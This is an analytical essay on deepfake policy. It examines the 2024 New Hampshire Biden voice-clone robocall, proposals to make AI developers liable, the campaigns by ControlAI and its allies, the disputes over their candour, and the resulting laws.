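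Contrary to what Miotti and Wasil expected, a company further up the chain did pay. Phone companies have to vouch for the caller IDs they pass on, and the FCC found that Lingo had vouched for Kramer's false one without making reasonable checks on its customer. The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty, and Lingo settled for $1 million and promised to check its customers properly, under a decree attached to the FCC's *Order* (2024). Voice Broadcasting, Life and Lingo also settled with the voters. Miotti and Wasil could fairly reply that their supply chain consists of AI and computing companies, not phone companies. But the case supports them in one way, because Lingo's offence was failing to know its customer, which is close to what they want to forbid in AI companies. It suggests that such a duty can work when a regulator already has the rule and the staff to enforce it.

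ElevenLabs was not a defendant in the voters' lawsuit, and the FCC penalized Kramer and Lingo. A person familiar with the matter told Murphy and colleagues that ElevenLabs had suspended the account used to make the recording.

### Would the proposed law have stopped the call?

ElevenLabs already did some of what Miotti and Wasil ask of a provider. It ran its model on its own servers, so it could cut off users, and it required a credit card payment to clone a voice, which is at least a weak identity check. These measures didn't stop Carpenter and helped only afterwards, when the company had to work out whose account to suspend.

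A threat of liability might have made ElevenLabs do more, such as refuse to clone the voices of prominent politicians. At the time it allowed such clones if listeners could tell they were parody. Five of its 40 staff worked on moderating content. A court would have had to decide whether these measures amounted to reasonable care, and it isn't obvious how it would have ruled. Looking into the user's intentions wouldn't have helped much either, because according to Kramer, Carpenter didn't know what the recording was for.

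Detection after the event was also poor. When Bloomberg journalists ran a recording of the call through ElevenLabs' detector, it gave a 2% chance that the company's software had produced the voice. After Pindrop cleaned up the audio, the same detector gave 84%. Every robocall travels over a phone line, which degrades sound enough to hide the traces that detectors rely on.

A court could not use my best guess about what would have happened under the law, but the law would most likely have worked through a simple block on well-known voices.

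 Kramer would then have had to find another speech system or hire an impressionist.

### Elections for urgency, sex and fraud for the duties

Elections matter more to the case for acting quickly than to the duties themselves. Miotti and Wasil point to the many countries voting in 2024. ControlAI's shorter version of January 2024, *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* (also the title of the later open letter), says that half the world's population faces elections that year. But both documents list sexual material and fraud as what a developer must prevent.

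The gap is only partial, because Miotti and Wasil also state the developer's duty more broadly, as taking reasonable steps against deepfakes in general, and give their specific measures as examples. The Biden call could also count as fraud, since the FCC found that Kramer meant to defraud voters. It's harder to apply that word to a fake recording in which a candidate insults pensioners. Such a recording might well affect an election, but it cheats nobody out of money, and a developer who had blocked pornography and scams could reasonably claim to have done what the list requires.

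The choice has a practical reason. A developer can train a model never to produce nudity and lose few legitimate customers, but it's harder to train one to tell a faked speech by a politician that is meant to deceive from one that is meant as comedy.

### Open-weight models

The requirement that users can't easily get round the safeguards would be very hard for an open-weight model to meet, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. Read strictly, the proposal would make it unlawful to release the weights of a capable image or voice model.

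Miotti and Wasil seem to accept this, since in their version of the New Hampshire case malicious users can reach the technology only through a company's servers. But they never discuss what would be lost. Their replies to objections cover free speech, watermarking and existing laws, not the researchers or small companies that rely on open models.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) presents the case against such restrictions. Controls on distributing software don't work well when anyone can copy it, and a closed model can also be dangerous if outsiders can't see how people use it. The paper instead favours measures including liability for companies that distribute open models commercially. The EU's product liability directive already makes the same distinction, exempting free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

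*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), by contrast, argues that the choices of developers and distribution platforms predictably affect how people misuse video generators, including open-weight ones. A duty on the developer can therefore still serve a purpose once weights are public. The paper also warns that some precautions, such as releasing a model in stages, are harder for academics and small developers than for large companies. Arkansas has since adopted a "reasonable safeguards" test for image generators, which leaves courts with the hard question of what counts as reasonable for an open model.

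I don't see how any version of the duty could deliver what the New Hampshire scenario promises.

Old weights would still circulate, and so would new ones from countries without such a law. A duty could make good deepfake tools less convenient and less common, which may be worthwhile, but it couldn't confine them to company servers.

### Impressionists and other substitutes

Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that the Biden call was a fixed recording, so Kramer could have hired a voice impersonator and got much the same result. If that's right, even a perfect block at ElevenLabs would not have prevented such a call. They also found that deceptive political fakes in general were cheap to produce without AI.

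Miotti and Wasil don't answer this. Their best reply would probably be that an impressionist is another person who has to agree to take part, and might refuse or talk. That is some protection, but it wouldn't have been much here, because Kramer brought in another person, Carpenter, anyway. Carpenter did talk, but only a month after the primary.

The objection is much weaker when applied to sexual deepfakes. A schoolboy can't hire an actor to produce a convincing nude of a classmate, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves count sexual images made without consent among the real dangers of AI. The objection therefore weakens the election part of the argument, which supplies the urgency, more than the part about sexual deepfakes, which supplies the developer's specific duties.

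### Free speech and satire

An American law against deepfakes would have to comply with the First Amendment. Miotti and Wasil argue that copyright and defamation law already restrict some speech while allowing the rest. Copyright has exceptions for fair use. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) the Supreme Court made it hard for public officials to win defamation cases, and in *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988) it protected parody. A deepfake law could include similar exceptions, and ControlAI's definition excludes satire, memes and parody.

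This shows that such a law is possible, but the precedents fit developers less well than they seem to. A court in a defamation case examines material that has already been published, including who published it and how, whereas a developer has to decide in advance what to allow for every user. A clip that is plainly a joke on a comedy programme can deceive people when someone plays it over the phone. ElevenLabs' exception for parody ran into this problem. A company that might be sued over deceptive clips and gains little from jokes will probably refuse to generate either.

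The legal standards also differ. Under *Sullivan*, a public official has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Miotti and Wasil want companies to be liable for negligence, which is much easier to prove. The lower standard may be justified because the company isn't the one speaking, but they don't argue this, and a court would certainly want them to.

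### Watermarks

A milder law might only require developers to watermark whatever their models produce with a hidden statistical signal that software can detect. Miotti and Wasil think this is inadequate for two reasons. First, a sexual deepfake humiliates its victim even if everyone knows it's fake. Second, researchers at Harvard had shown that a determined attacker can remove watermarks, and they expected this to get easier as models improved.

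The point about humiliation is convincing, but it doesn't carry over to elections. A voter who knows that Biden's voice is fake has mostly escaped the harm, so a label that reached the listener would help a lot. But it's hard to see how a label would reach somebody answering the phone.

Miotti and Wasil fault watermarks because a skilled person can strip them out, but a skilled person can also train away the refusals they want developers to build into models. They could consistently say that both measures are worth having against lazy or unskilled users, who are probably the majority, and they do accept watermarks as a supplement. But then their case for preferring safeguards to watermarks has to rest on the harm that labelled deepfakes do, which is mainly sexual.

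### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

Bao Kham Chau and George He reached a similar conclusion in 2025, but argued from ordinary liability law. The Berkman Klein Center's *Audio deepfakes and the regulation of the landlords of creativity* summarises their view that the companies with the resources to build the underlying models should be liable for most misuse of them, because these companies are the "cheapest cost avoiders".

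The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that if several people could prevent an accident, the law should put its cost on whoever could prevent it most cheaply, since that person then has a reason to do so. If each of the 9,581 calls in New Hampshire had reached a voter who spent five minutes checking whether it was real, the checking would have taken about 800 hours for this one robocall. ElevenLabs could probably have blocked the cloning of Biden's voice in less time, and the block would also have worked against anyone who tried the same thing after Kramer.

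Chau and He compare the companies to landlords, who own the building, rent out access and have to keep it fit to live in. The company would be liable by default but could reduce its liability by limiting what unidentified customers can do and keeping records that link each output to the user who asked for it. If someone asked for the voice of a public figure, the company should warn the user, keep the recording and notify that public figure. In New Hampshire, this might have given Biden's staff more than a day's notice, since Carpenter made the recording on Saturday morning and the calls went out on Sunday evening.

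It isn't always clear who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that developers know their models' weaknesses but not what people will use them for, while users are in the opposite position. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), citing earlier work on accountability, notes that companies in a long chain often can't see past the firms they have contracts with. The argument for holding ElevenLabs liable is strong when it deals directly with Carpenter, but it gets weaker with each company between the developer and the person making the fake.

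Chau and He also disagree with ControlAI about open models. They would impose no liability on an organisation that trains a model and makes no money from it, and they give Meta's release of Llama as an example. ControlAI considers a free download that nobody can monitor close to the worst case. Chau and He's agreement with ControlAI therefore gives independent support to duties on companies that sell access to models, but not to restrictions on giving models away.

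### Three links to catastrophic risk

The arguments so far don't depend on whether AI might kill everyone. A person who thought that idea absurd could still want ElevenLabs to block the cloning of politicians' voices. Linking deepfakes to catastrophic risk requires a further argument, and there are at least three candidates, which people tend to treat as one.

Deepfakes and catastrophic risk call for the same legal tools. Liability for developers, checks on customers and monitoring by computing providers could all help against someone trying to build a weapon with AI. Miotti and Wasil support their proposal for computing providers partly with an earlier paper about customer checks for the most advanced AI. The duty on these providers suits catastrophic risk better than deepfakes. Training a very powerful model takes a great deal of rented computing power, which providers are well placed to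 notice, but someone can make a deepfake on one good home computer without any provider noticing. This suggests that Miotti and Wasil had more than deepfakes in mind when they chose the tools, though it doesn't show that they were insincere about deepfakes.

Another link is that deepfakes are an early, visible case of AI advancing faster than the rules. Miotti and Wasil nearly say this in their conclusion, calling deepfakes one of the first clear cases in which rapid progress in AI threatens individuals and society. That's a fair reason for legislators to pay attention, but it's weak evidence about extinction, because slow legislation on voice cloning has almost no bearing on whether people will lose control of a much more capable system. Regulators weren't always slow, either. Eighteen days after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC confirmed that existing restrictions on robocalls covered voices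 made with AI.

The remaining link is through public reasoning. If people can't agree on which recordings are real, they may also be worse at recognising a dangerous development in AI and deciding how to respond. This is the only one of the three links in which damage to elections would itself make catastrophe more likely. It also most needs evidence, since somebody would have to show that deepfakes harm public judgement in general and that this harm extends to decisions about AI. Miotti and Wasil don't develop it. The nearest thing to a mechanism is the liar's dividend, but that concerns politicians escaping blame for real recordings, which is quite different from a society failing to notice that its AI systems are out of control.

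The deepfake paper concludes with a hope for guardrails against later threats from AI. This hope relies mainly on the shared tools, and the conclusion doesn't say what the later threats are. For more policy proposals, the paper refers readers to two earlier papers by the same authors, one about a treaty to cap the computing power used for advanced AI and the other about extinction risk. The word "extinction" appears in the deepfake paper only in the list of references, in the title of the second of these papers.

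## The campaigns to ban deepfakes, and the dispute over their candour

Miotti and Wasil's paper was part of a campaign that ControlAI ran from December 2023 to June 2024. Two related efforts began in February 2024: an open letter that Andrew Critch organised, and a coalition called the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes. All three demanded that developers be given duties, and several organisations took part in more than one. Two years later, people who agree that AI might kill everyone argued in public about whether ControlAI's campaign had been honest.

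### ControlAI in Westminster and Edinburgh

ControlAI first asked politicians to support a statement that deepfakes "must be banned" and that the law should cover the companies producing the technology as well as the people making and spreading fakes. To appear beside the statement with a photograph, a member of either House of Parliament only had to send an email. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* also included two harder requests. The quicker option was for an MP to add an amendment, already drafted by ControlAI, to a bill going through Parliament. The other was to sponsor a whole bill that ControlAI had prepared with parliamentary lawyers.

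By ControlAI's own count, 64 legislators from Westminster and the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland supported the statement. They ranged from Miriam Cates, on the right of the Conservative Party, to Richard Burgon, on the left of Labour, and included Robert Buckland, the former justice secretary who thought Britain unready for a "deepfake general election".

The group also paid for publicity in Scotland, where the political magazine Holyrood ran a sponsored article by one of the group's policy analysts on 27 February 2024. *Deepfakes are a growing threat to our democracy and our privacy* (Toura, 2024) described a fake recording of Keir Starmer swearing at his staff, another of the London mayor Sadiq Khan, and the Biden calls in New Hampshire. Toura proposed regulating "a small number of well-funded AI companies and cloud providers" instead of chasing millions of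 anonymous users.

Two days later Kevin Stewart, a Scottish National Party member who also appears among ControlAI's supporters, lodged a motion in the Scottish Parliament, *ControlAI Campaign* (2024). Eighteen other members backed it. The motion supported the campaign's goals but asked the UK government only to consider making deepfakes a crime and "holding model developers and computer and service providers liable for negligence". "Computer" is probably a slip for "compute", the campaigners' term for rented computing power, which suggests that the motion closely followed ControlAI's proposal.

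### Critch's open letter

The open letter, *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*, appeared on 21 February 2024 and made three demands of legislators:

1. Make all deepfake child pornography a crime, even when the children are fictional.
2. Set criminal penalties for anyone who knowingly creates harmful deepfakes or knowingly helps to spread them.
3. Oblige those who develop or distribute audio and visual software to stop it from producing harmful deepfakes, and make them liable if users can get round the safeguards too easily.

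The last demand, the developer obligation, is narrower than ControlAI's version in that it leaves out companies that rent out computing power. It also covers only audio and visual products, so a company that trained only language models would have had no new duties under it, however dangerous its models were.

The open letter had more than 300 signatories when it was announced, according to the press release, PR Newswire's *More than 300 international experts release open letter* (2024). Insurance Journal counted over 400 the same morning, and Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024) reported more than 850 two days later. The letter's own page eventually showed 1,655.

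The letter was signed both by people who warn of AI catastrophe and by people who work on AI's present harms, such as biased face recognition. The two camps seldom sign the same things, and the second often regards talk of extinction as a distraction. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both prominent in the first camp, signed alongside Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. Other signatories included two former presidents of Estonia, researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and well-known sceptic about AI takeover. Buolamwini's statement in the press release concerned "biometric rights" and the humiliation of women and girls, which are reasons to support the letter that don't depend on catastrophic risk.

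The organisers were less varied. Silicon UK's *Open Letter Urges AI Deepfake Regulation* reported that a company funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, runs the website that hosted the letter, and that Tallinn also signed it. The press release introduced Critch as an AI researcher at Berkeley. According to his online profile, he also volunteers for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The release did name the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI among the organisations that helped prepare or promote the letter, so a reader who recognised those names could have worked out the connection.

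The letter listed elections third among its eight reasons, after pornography and fraud, but some journalists put elections first. The Decoder's headline was *AI researchers' open letter demands action on deepfakes before they destroy democracy*. This is much stronger than anything in the letter, where the closest phrase is "a growing threat to democratic processes".

### The Ban Deepfakes coalition

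ControlAI claims to have "spearheaded" the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, and the Future of Life Institute writes that "we launched" it. Both groups were in it from the start, along with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Encode Justice. Other members included the children's charity Plan International and the women's rights group Equality Now. ControlAI lists as an achievement that these allies were "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere".

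The allies addressed their own audiences with different stories. In July 2024 the National Organization for Women held an online briefing for journalists. In August the singer Annie Lennox and the Artist Rights Alliance joined the campaign. Cumming (2024), in *Artist Rights Alliance, Annie Lennox Speak Out with Ban Deepfakes Campaign*, quoted Lennox on sexual abuse and the Alliance's director on musicians' livelihoods, and neither mentioned elections. The Future of Life Institute analysed the deepfake bills in Congress and recommended changes that would make developers liable.

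By October the coalition could cite members of Congress from both parties. Jake LaTurner, a Kansas Republican, and Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, both wanted developers to be held liable, and LaTurner warned that deepfakes "could harm our election systems". Cumming presented their remarks as a bipartisan call "as we approach the U.S. presidential election", but most of the supporting statements that followed concerned sexual deepfakes. The actor Ashley Judd, who described herself as a victim, said that the only effective remedy was "meaningful liability for the AI companies that develop and deploy these technologies".

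### The liability polls

To show that the public agreed, the coalition cited three poll results without naming the pollster. Of the respondents, 84% said companies should be liable when people use their models to make fake political content, and 4% said they shouldn't. Legislation to that effect had 70% in favour and 13% against. For the New Hampshire call, 66% wanted ElevenLabs held liable and 14% were opposed.

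All three came from a survey of 1,103 American voters that the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) conducted on 12 February 2024, three weeks after the call. AIPI's *Poll* reports a margin of error of 4.6 percentage points. A simple random sample of 1,103 people would have a margin of about 3 points, so the larger figure presumably allows for weighting, which pollsters use to make a sample resemble the electorate. The poll was therefore about as precise as a random sample of 450 people, but sampling error is still far too small to explain a result of 84% to 4%.

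The wording is a bigger problem. AIPI's summary paraphrases the questions and is inconsistent. Its opening paragraph puts the share who would hold ElevenLabs liable at more than 80%, but its list of results gives 66%. To its credit, the coalition used the lower figure. In a question about someone who uses a model to help create a virus, the summary first describes the 13% minority as people who would hold only the individual liable, and later as people who would not hold the company liable. The two descriptions are close, but a respondent who thought nobody should be liable would fit only the second.

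Support was also 18 points lower when the question was about a real company rather than the general principle, and the share with no opinion rose from 12% to 20%. The questions differ in other ways, so specificity may not explain all of the change, but the gap is a reason not to quote the 84% as support for any particular bill.

People will also agree that almost everyone involved should be liable if they don't have to choose. In January 2024, after fake pornographic images of Taylor Swift spread online, AIPI's *Poll* of 975 voters found 91% in favour of liability for individuals who use AI models to make deepfake pornography, and 87% in favour of liability for the companies that create the models. Respondents can support liability without having a view on who pays first, whether the company must have been careless, or what happens to models that anyone can download, all of which a bill has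 to settle.

Surveys from the other side have the same weakness. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, found that 77% of voters wanted free speech to be the government's main priority when regulating AI. In the same survey, 74% thought it more important to protect people from misinformation than to protect free speech. At least half the respondents must have agreed with both. When FIRE made registered voters choose between protecting political speech and stopping deceptive content, 47% chose speech and 37% chose stopping deception. A question that mentioned the harm to satire or political comment might have reduced AIPI's majorities too, though it is hard to guess by how much.

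The polls show that the idea of holding developers liable was popular in both parties. Support for legislation was 71% among Republicans and 74% among Democrats, so a legislator could reasonably conclude that voting for such a law would not be unpopular. But the polls are little evidence of whether voters cared enough to reward anyone for it, and AIPI itself described AI as less salient than other political issues. Many respondents may have been new to the subject, since only 42% of Americans know what a deepfake is, according to ControlAI's campaign page.

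The pollster, AIPI, also had an interest in the answers and is open about it. Its release describes its aim as preventing catastrophe and reducing the risk of extinction, and it wants "to gauge and shape public opinion". The same survey asked about bioterrorism, and AIPI pointed out that the answers ran "along similar lines as views on political deepfakes". This is the plainest form of the argument from deepfakes to catastrophic risk, that voters who want one kind of liability also want the other. The coalition reproduced the deepfake results but left out the bioterrorism ones.

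Its August press release may have stretched one of the figures. According to the release, 75% of Americans would hold developers liable "when their image-generating models are used for harm". AIPI had found 75% support for holding developers liable when people use AI-generated content for scams and deceptive political tactics. If this was the source, the release, which was mainly about sexual abuse, presented a finding about fraud and politics as one about images.

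Other surveys also found large majorities for restricting deepfakes, but they were less directly about developers. The Future of Life Institute quotes a Pew finding that 77% of Americans favoured restrictions on creating and using them. ControlAI puts support for a ban at between 74% in Italy and 86% in Britain, but doesn't name the pollster.

### Elections, sexual imagery and extinction in the campaign texts

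The campaigners changed their emphasis to suit their readers, which is normal in politics but makes it hard to tell how much of the campaign was about elections.

| Text | Main readers | Harms with most weight | Mention of catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's short version of *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*, January 2024 | Public and legislators | Sexual material and fraud; elections as a reason for haste | None |
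| Miotti and Wasil, February 2024 | Policymakers | Sexual abuse, fraud, manipulation of voters, national security | Hope for guardrails against later threats; "extinction" in one reference |
| ControlAI's statement, 2024 | UK legislators | Sexual imagery, fraud, undermining democracy | None |
| Toura, February 2024 | Scottish politicians | Mostly political examples | None |
| *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*, the open letter | Public | Pornography and fraud, then elections | Opening line on "significant harm to humanity" |
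| AIPI, February 2024 | Journalists and politicians | Elections, then bioterrorism | Extinction, as part of its mission |
| Cumming, August 2024 | Journalists | Sexual abuse, artists' livelihoods | Note about the 2023 letter calling for a pause |
| Cumming, October 2024 | American public | Elections in the opening, then mainly sexual abuse | "Extreme large-scale risks", in a note about the institute |

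The Future of Life Institute's *Disrupting the Deepfake Pipeline in Europe* (Tsalidis, 2024) is at the far end of this range. Tsalidis argued almost entirely from sexual deepfakes because she wanted to use an EU directive on violence against women to make developers criminally liable.

ControlAI described the purposes of deepfakes slightly differently to the public and to members of Parliament, who have a professional interest in elections. The last purpose listed on its public page is misinformation, while the last in its statement for members of Parliament is to "undermine democracy".

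Only AIPI told its readers plainly that fear of extinction lay behind its work. The open letter opens with a warning about harm to humanity, but as background, and does not list it among its reasons. Hamza Chaudhry, a member of the Future of Life Institute's staff, referred to a threat to humanity in the title of an April 2024 article in The Hill, "Humanity is one convincing deepfake away from a global catastrophe". The institute's summary says the article is about the power of deepfakes to destabilise democracy and national security, which is a different fear from losing control of a superintelligent system.

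All of this was public. ControlAI's press page lists coverage from October 2023, two months before the deepfake campaign began, with headlines about a one-in-four chance that AI destroys humanity. Another item, from May 2024, in the middle of the campaign, contains a warning that humanity has no strong protection against AI. A legislator who looked the group up would have found its main concern within minutes, but could not have learned it from the statement alone.

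Whether that matters depends on the law. A women's organisation that wants developers to block fake nudes loses nothing if an ally wants the same thing for a second reason. But if the second reason affects what is in the bill, the other campaigners have some cause to want to know about it. The duty on computing providers, which does little against deepfakes, is the obvious example.

### Alfour, Habryka and the charge of bad faith

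In February 2026 Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's later strategy, published an essay accusing much of the AI safety community of avoiding the subject of extinction. Alfour argued that people who believed AI might kill everyone kept choosing respectable work over telling politicians so. They tested models, did technical research or joined think tanks that hardly ever mentioned extinction.

He admitted that ControlAI had once behaved in a similar way. It had started with short campaigns around the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes, partly to start raising money. These had covered extinction among many other topics. Once ControlAI had raised enough money for a long campaign, it concentrated on superintelligence and extinction.

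A reader replied that he was glad ControlAI had stopped campaigning on deepfakes, since working on "current issues" often led people to scaremonger. Alfour answered that the group had not misled anyone, and that the passage in his essay was an argument against running more campaigns of that kind. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many people who worry about AI write, then said that he found the campaign page misleading and guessed that ControlAI had made it in bad faith.

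Habryka thought the campaign had made deepfakes look like a much bigger problem than they are, and had relied on mood instead of argument. Alfour pointed to the campaign's page, which listed several reasons for concern: deepfakes make identity theft and scams easier, people use them to make pornography of others without consent, anybody can produce them, and people who aren't public figures are at risk too. He said the fuller arguments were in the policy report, and asked Habryka which passages exaggerated the harm and by how much.

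That was a fair question, because the page gives almost no figures. It is hard to call the page alarmist about sexual deepfakes, since Hawkins and colleagues later found tens of thousands of downloadable models for imitating real people. But some of its other claims go too far. ControlAI says it is "simply impossible" to make watermarks that AI can't easily remove, but the research Miotti and Wasil had cited was about determined attackers. It also calls new laws essential "to keep humanity in control of deepfakes", which makes a problem of abuse and fraud sound like a struggle for human survival.

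Habryka also objected more broadly that, leaving extinction aside, substantial regulation of AI because of deepfakes would plainly not be worth it. He offered to make that case, and Alfour told him to go ahead. Neither man had measured the costs, so the objection is an opinion until someone does the calculation. One participant in *Where are all the deepfakes*, a discussion on another forum, was similarly sceptical, calling the fear "pretty overhyped" because society already had reasonable defences against fake images.

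**Choice of statistics.** Habryka called the page's figures extremely cherry-picked, but didn't say which ones he meant. The best candidates are the growth rates that recur in the campaign's texts, such as a 400% rise in sexual deepfakes and a 3,000% rise in deepfake fraud between 2022 and 2023. A rise of 3,000% means 31 times as many cases, which could be from 10 to 310 or from 10,000 to 310,000. *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*, ControlAI's text of January 2024, gives no starting number, so a reader can't tell how serious the problem had become.

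The campaigners also handled these numbers carelessly. In the open letter, 400% is the growth in sexual content over a single year, while the total number of deepfakes rises by 550% between 2019 and 2023. In the press release for the letter, 400% is the growth in all deepfakes over those four years. The mistake weakened the claim, so it looks like haste rather than deceit.

Another statistic that campaigners often cited does little to support the charge of cherry-picking. The letter's drafters reported that pornography makes up 98% of deepfake videos, which leaves only 2% for all other uses, including politics. Campaigners who mainly wanted to frighten people about elections would have had good reason to omit that figure.

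Habryka suspected that ControlAI's staff mostly wanted to slow AI down, and he would have been surprised if they really thought deepfakes were terrible. Alfour answered this less directly than the other points. He said that most people find non-consensual pornography abhorrent and consider it a moral priority, especially if they set aside the risk of extinction or haven't heard of it. He added that he had probably spent more time on the question than Habryka had.

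There is some evidence that ControlAI had mixed motives. Its central concern is extinction, its proposal included tools better suited to catastrophic risk than to deepfakes, and Alfour linked the early campaigns to funding. His remark is ambiguous. He may have meant that donors would pay for short campaigns on familiar issues, or that ControlAI needed some results to show before it could raise more. Neither reading implies that the staff were indifferent to the victims. A trade union may campaign for lorry drivers' rest breaks partly to recruit members, and still sincerely and rightly believe that drivers need them.

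So the charge of bad faith remains a guess about what other people believed, which is how Habryka presented it. A charge of incomplete candour is easier to support. In the same exchange, Alfour wrote that many people consider it dishonest for someone who believes in extinction risk and works in AI policy not to make that belief abundantly clear. ControlAI's 2024 statement for legislators doesn't meet that standard. Alfour comes close to conceding this in his essay, where he presents the deepfake campaign as an example of what the group had to leave behind.

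### The direct campaign and its 112 lawmakers

ControlAI began approaching British legislators about extinction in December 2024, and since March 2025 it has called this strategy the Direct Institutional Plan. Its staff brief politicians in person and then ask them to sign a public statement. Alfour's main evidence that candour works was that the staff had briefed over 150 lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 had given their support. He wrote that experts had been wrong to warn ControlAI that politicians wouldn't listen to talk of extinction.

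ControlAI's later *Campaign Statement* reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. It asserts that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. A legislator could sign it without personally expecting extinction or supporting the worldwide prohibition of superintelligence that ControlAI now wants.

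The reader who had welcomed the end of the deepfake campaign doubted that the number meant much. By his count, only 35 of the 112 sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The others were in the House of Lords or the devolved legislatures. He looked up five of the MPs at random. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, he found either nothing about AI or remarks on subjects such as deepfakes and data centres. He also found a parliamentary motion about AI chatbots from the same month that 33 MPs had signed, so it may not be hard to collect a few dozen names against some aspect of AI.

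Alfour replied that he had written his essay to show that the subject wasn't too extreme for politicians, not to report on ControlAI's effectiveness. He added that the House of Lords had held two debates on it in January 2026. He has the better of the argument on that narrower claim, since 35 MPs were willing to sign a statement that mentions extinction. But their signatures don't show that politicians will vote for anything costly, or that the direct approach achieves more than the work he criticised.

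Later in the year, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compared the campaign more systematically with eight other British campaigns and placed it at or near the top for speed. Its authors, lgonza and a co-author, belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they declared the conflict of interest. They counted 125 signatories by May 2026, with about three staff having worked on British legislators. Just under half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI signed. ControlAI gained more than 90 parliamentarians a year, while Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained roughly 45 a year, reaching 246 in about five and a half years.

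Signatures are a poor guide to results, though. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, another campaign in the comparison, collected 412 MPs' signatures on a motion and ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008. ControlAI's campaign has not led to a comparable law, and its supporters don't all want the same things from such a law. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who was leading the campaign by July 2026, said success would mean guardrails on superintelligence and also "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities".

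According to the comparison, ControlAI started in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts, but the group had publicly listed dozens of supportive legislators earlier that year during its deepfake campaign. Of the 63 people named on the deepfake statement, 22 also appear on the extinction statement as it stood in 2026, including Ben Lake, John McDonnell and Baroness Kidron. Seven more people on the extinction statement had backed Stewart's motion in Edinburgh. Together, these 29 people make up about a quarter of the roughly 120 names on that statement, even though several of the original supporters lost or gave up their seats in the July 2024 general election.

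The overlap may mean only that some politicians are willing to sign statements about AI. But the deepfake campaign may also have helped ControlAI more than Alfour's account of a false start suggests, by introducing it to people who would later listen to the larger warning. The clearest case is Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who signed both statements. In September 2026 he was due to propose a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) noted that such bills usually have little chance of becoming law without the government's backing.

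## Where the new legal duties fell

Legislators responded to the fear of election deepfakes mainly by regulating the people who distribute them, the campaigns that advertise with them and the platforms that carry them. Developers also acquired new legal duties between 2023 and 2026, but concern about elections contributed only to the duty to mark AI-made media so that software can recognise it. Legislators imposed the stronger duties in response to arguments about sexual images and catastrophic risk.

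The table gives the main measures as they stood on 5 December 2026. The third column is a judgement about which harm was most persuasive in the case for each measure, based on the reasons that sponsors and officials gave.

| Date | Measure | Harm that carried the argument | Who bears the duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order on AI | National security (safety tests); scams and fake media (labelling) | Developers, for safety tests; the Commerce Department, for labelling guidance | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
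| February 2024 | Technology companies' accord | Elections | Developers and platforms, voluntarily | No penalties |
| 17 September 2024 | California AB 2655 | Elections | Large platforms | A judge blocked it permanently in August 2025 |
| 17 September 2024 | California AB 2839 | Elections | People who distribute fakes | A judge found it unconstitutional in August 2025 |
| 17 September 2024 | California AB 2355 | Elections | Political advertisers | Outside both of those rulings |
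| 19 September 2024 | California SB 942 | Mixed: sexual images, scams, elections | Developers, who must mark output | In operation since August 2026 |
| 29 September 2024 | California SB 1047 | Catastrophic risk | Developers and computing providers | Newsom vetoed it |
| 2024 | EU AI Act, Article 50 | Mixed: misinformation, fraud, elections | Providers, who must mark output; people who publish deepfakes | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
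| May 2025 | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Sexual images | People who publish them; platforms | In force |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Frontier developers | In force |
| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Frontier developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| July 2026 | EU ban on "nudification" systems | Sexual images | Mainly providers | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
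| July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Frontier developers | Audits begin in 2028 |

Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most powerful models.

### Biden's order and the companies' accord

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, almost three months before somebody cloned his voice for the New Hampshire calls. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, reported that he made labelling a priority because of the possibility of false images and sounds, but their account doesn't mention elections. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told them that Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard cloned voices. Biden also worried about older Americans getting a call from a scammer who sounded like a relative.

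Biden's measures against fakes were modest. His order told the Commerce Department to write guidance on labelling AI-made content, but private developers did not have to follow it. Leading developers did have to share safety test results with the government, but Biden based that duty on the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the interest of national defence. Reed said Biden was also influenced by a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and had found more to worry about after watching it.

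The technology companies' accord of February 2024 applied only to elections, and its twenty signatories included AI developers such as OpenAI, Google, ElevenLabs and Stability AI. They promised to work on detecting and labelling deceptive fakes of candidates, and to respond when such fakes appeared on their services. But nobody could penalise a company that did little, so the accord placed no legal duty on developers. It is some evidence that developers accepted a share of the responsibility, or at least thought it wise to appear to.

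### Three election laws in California

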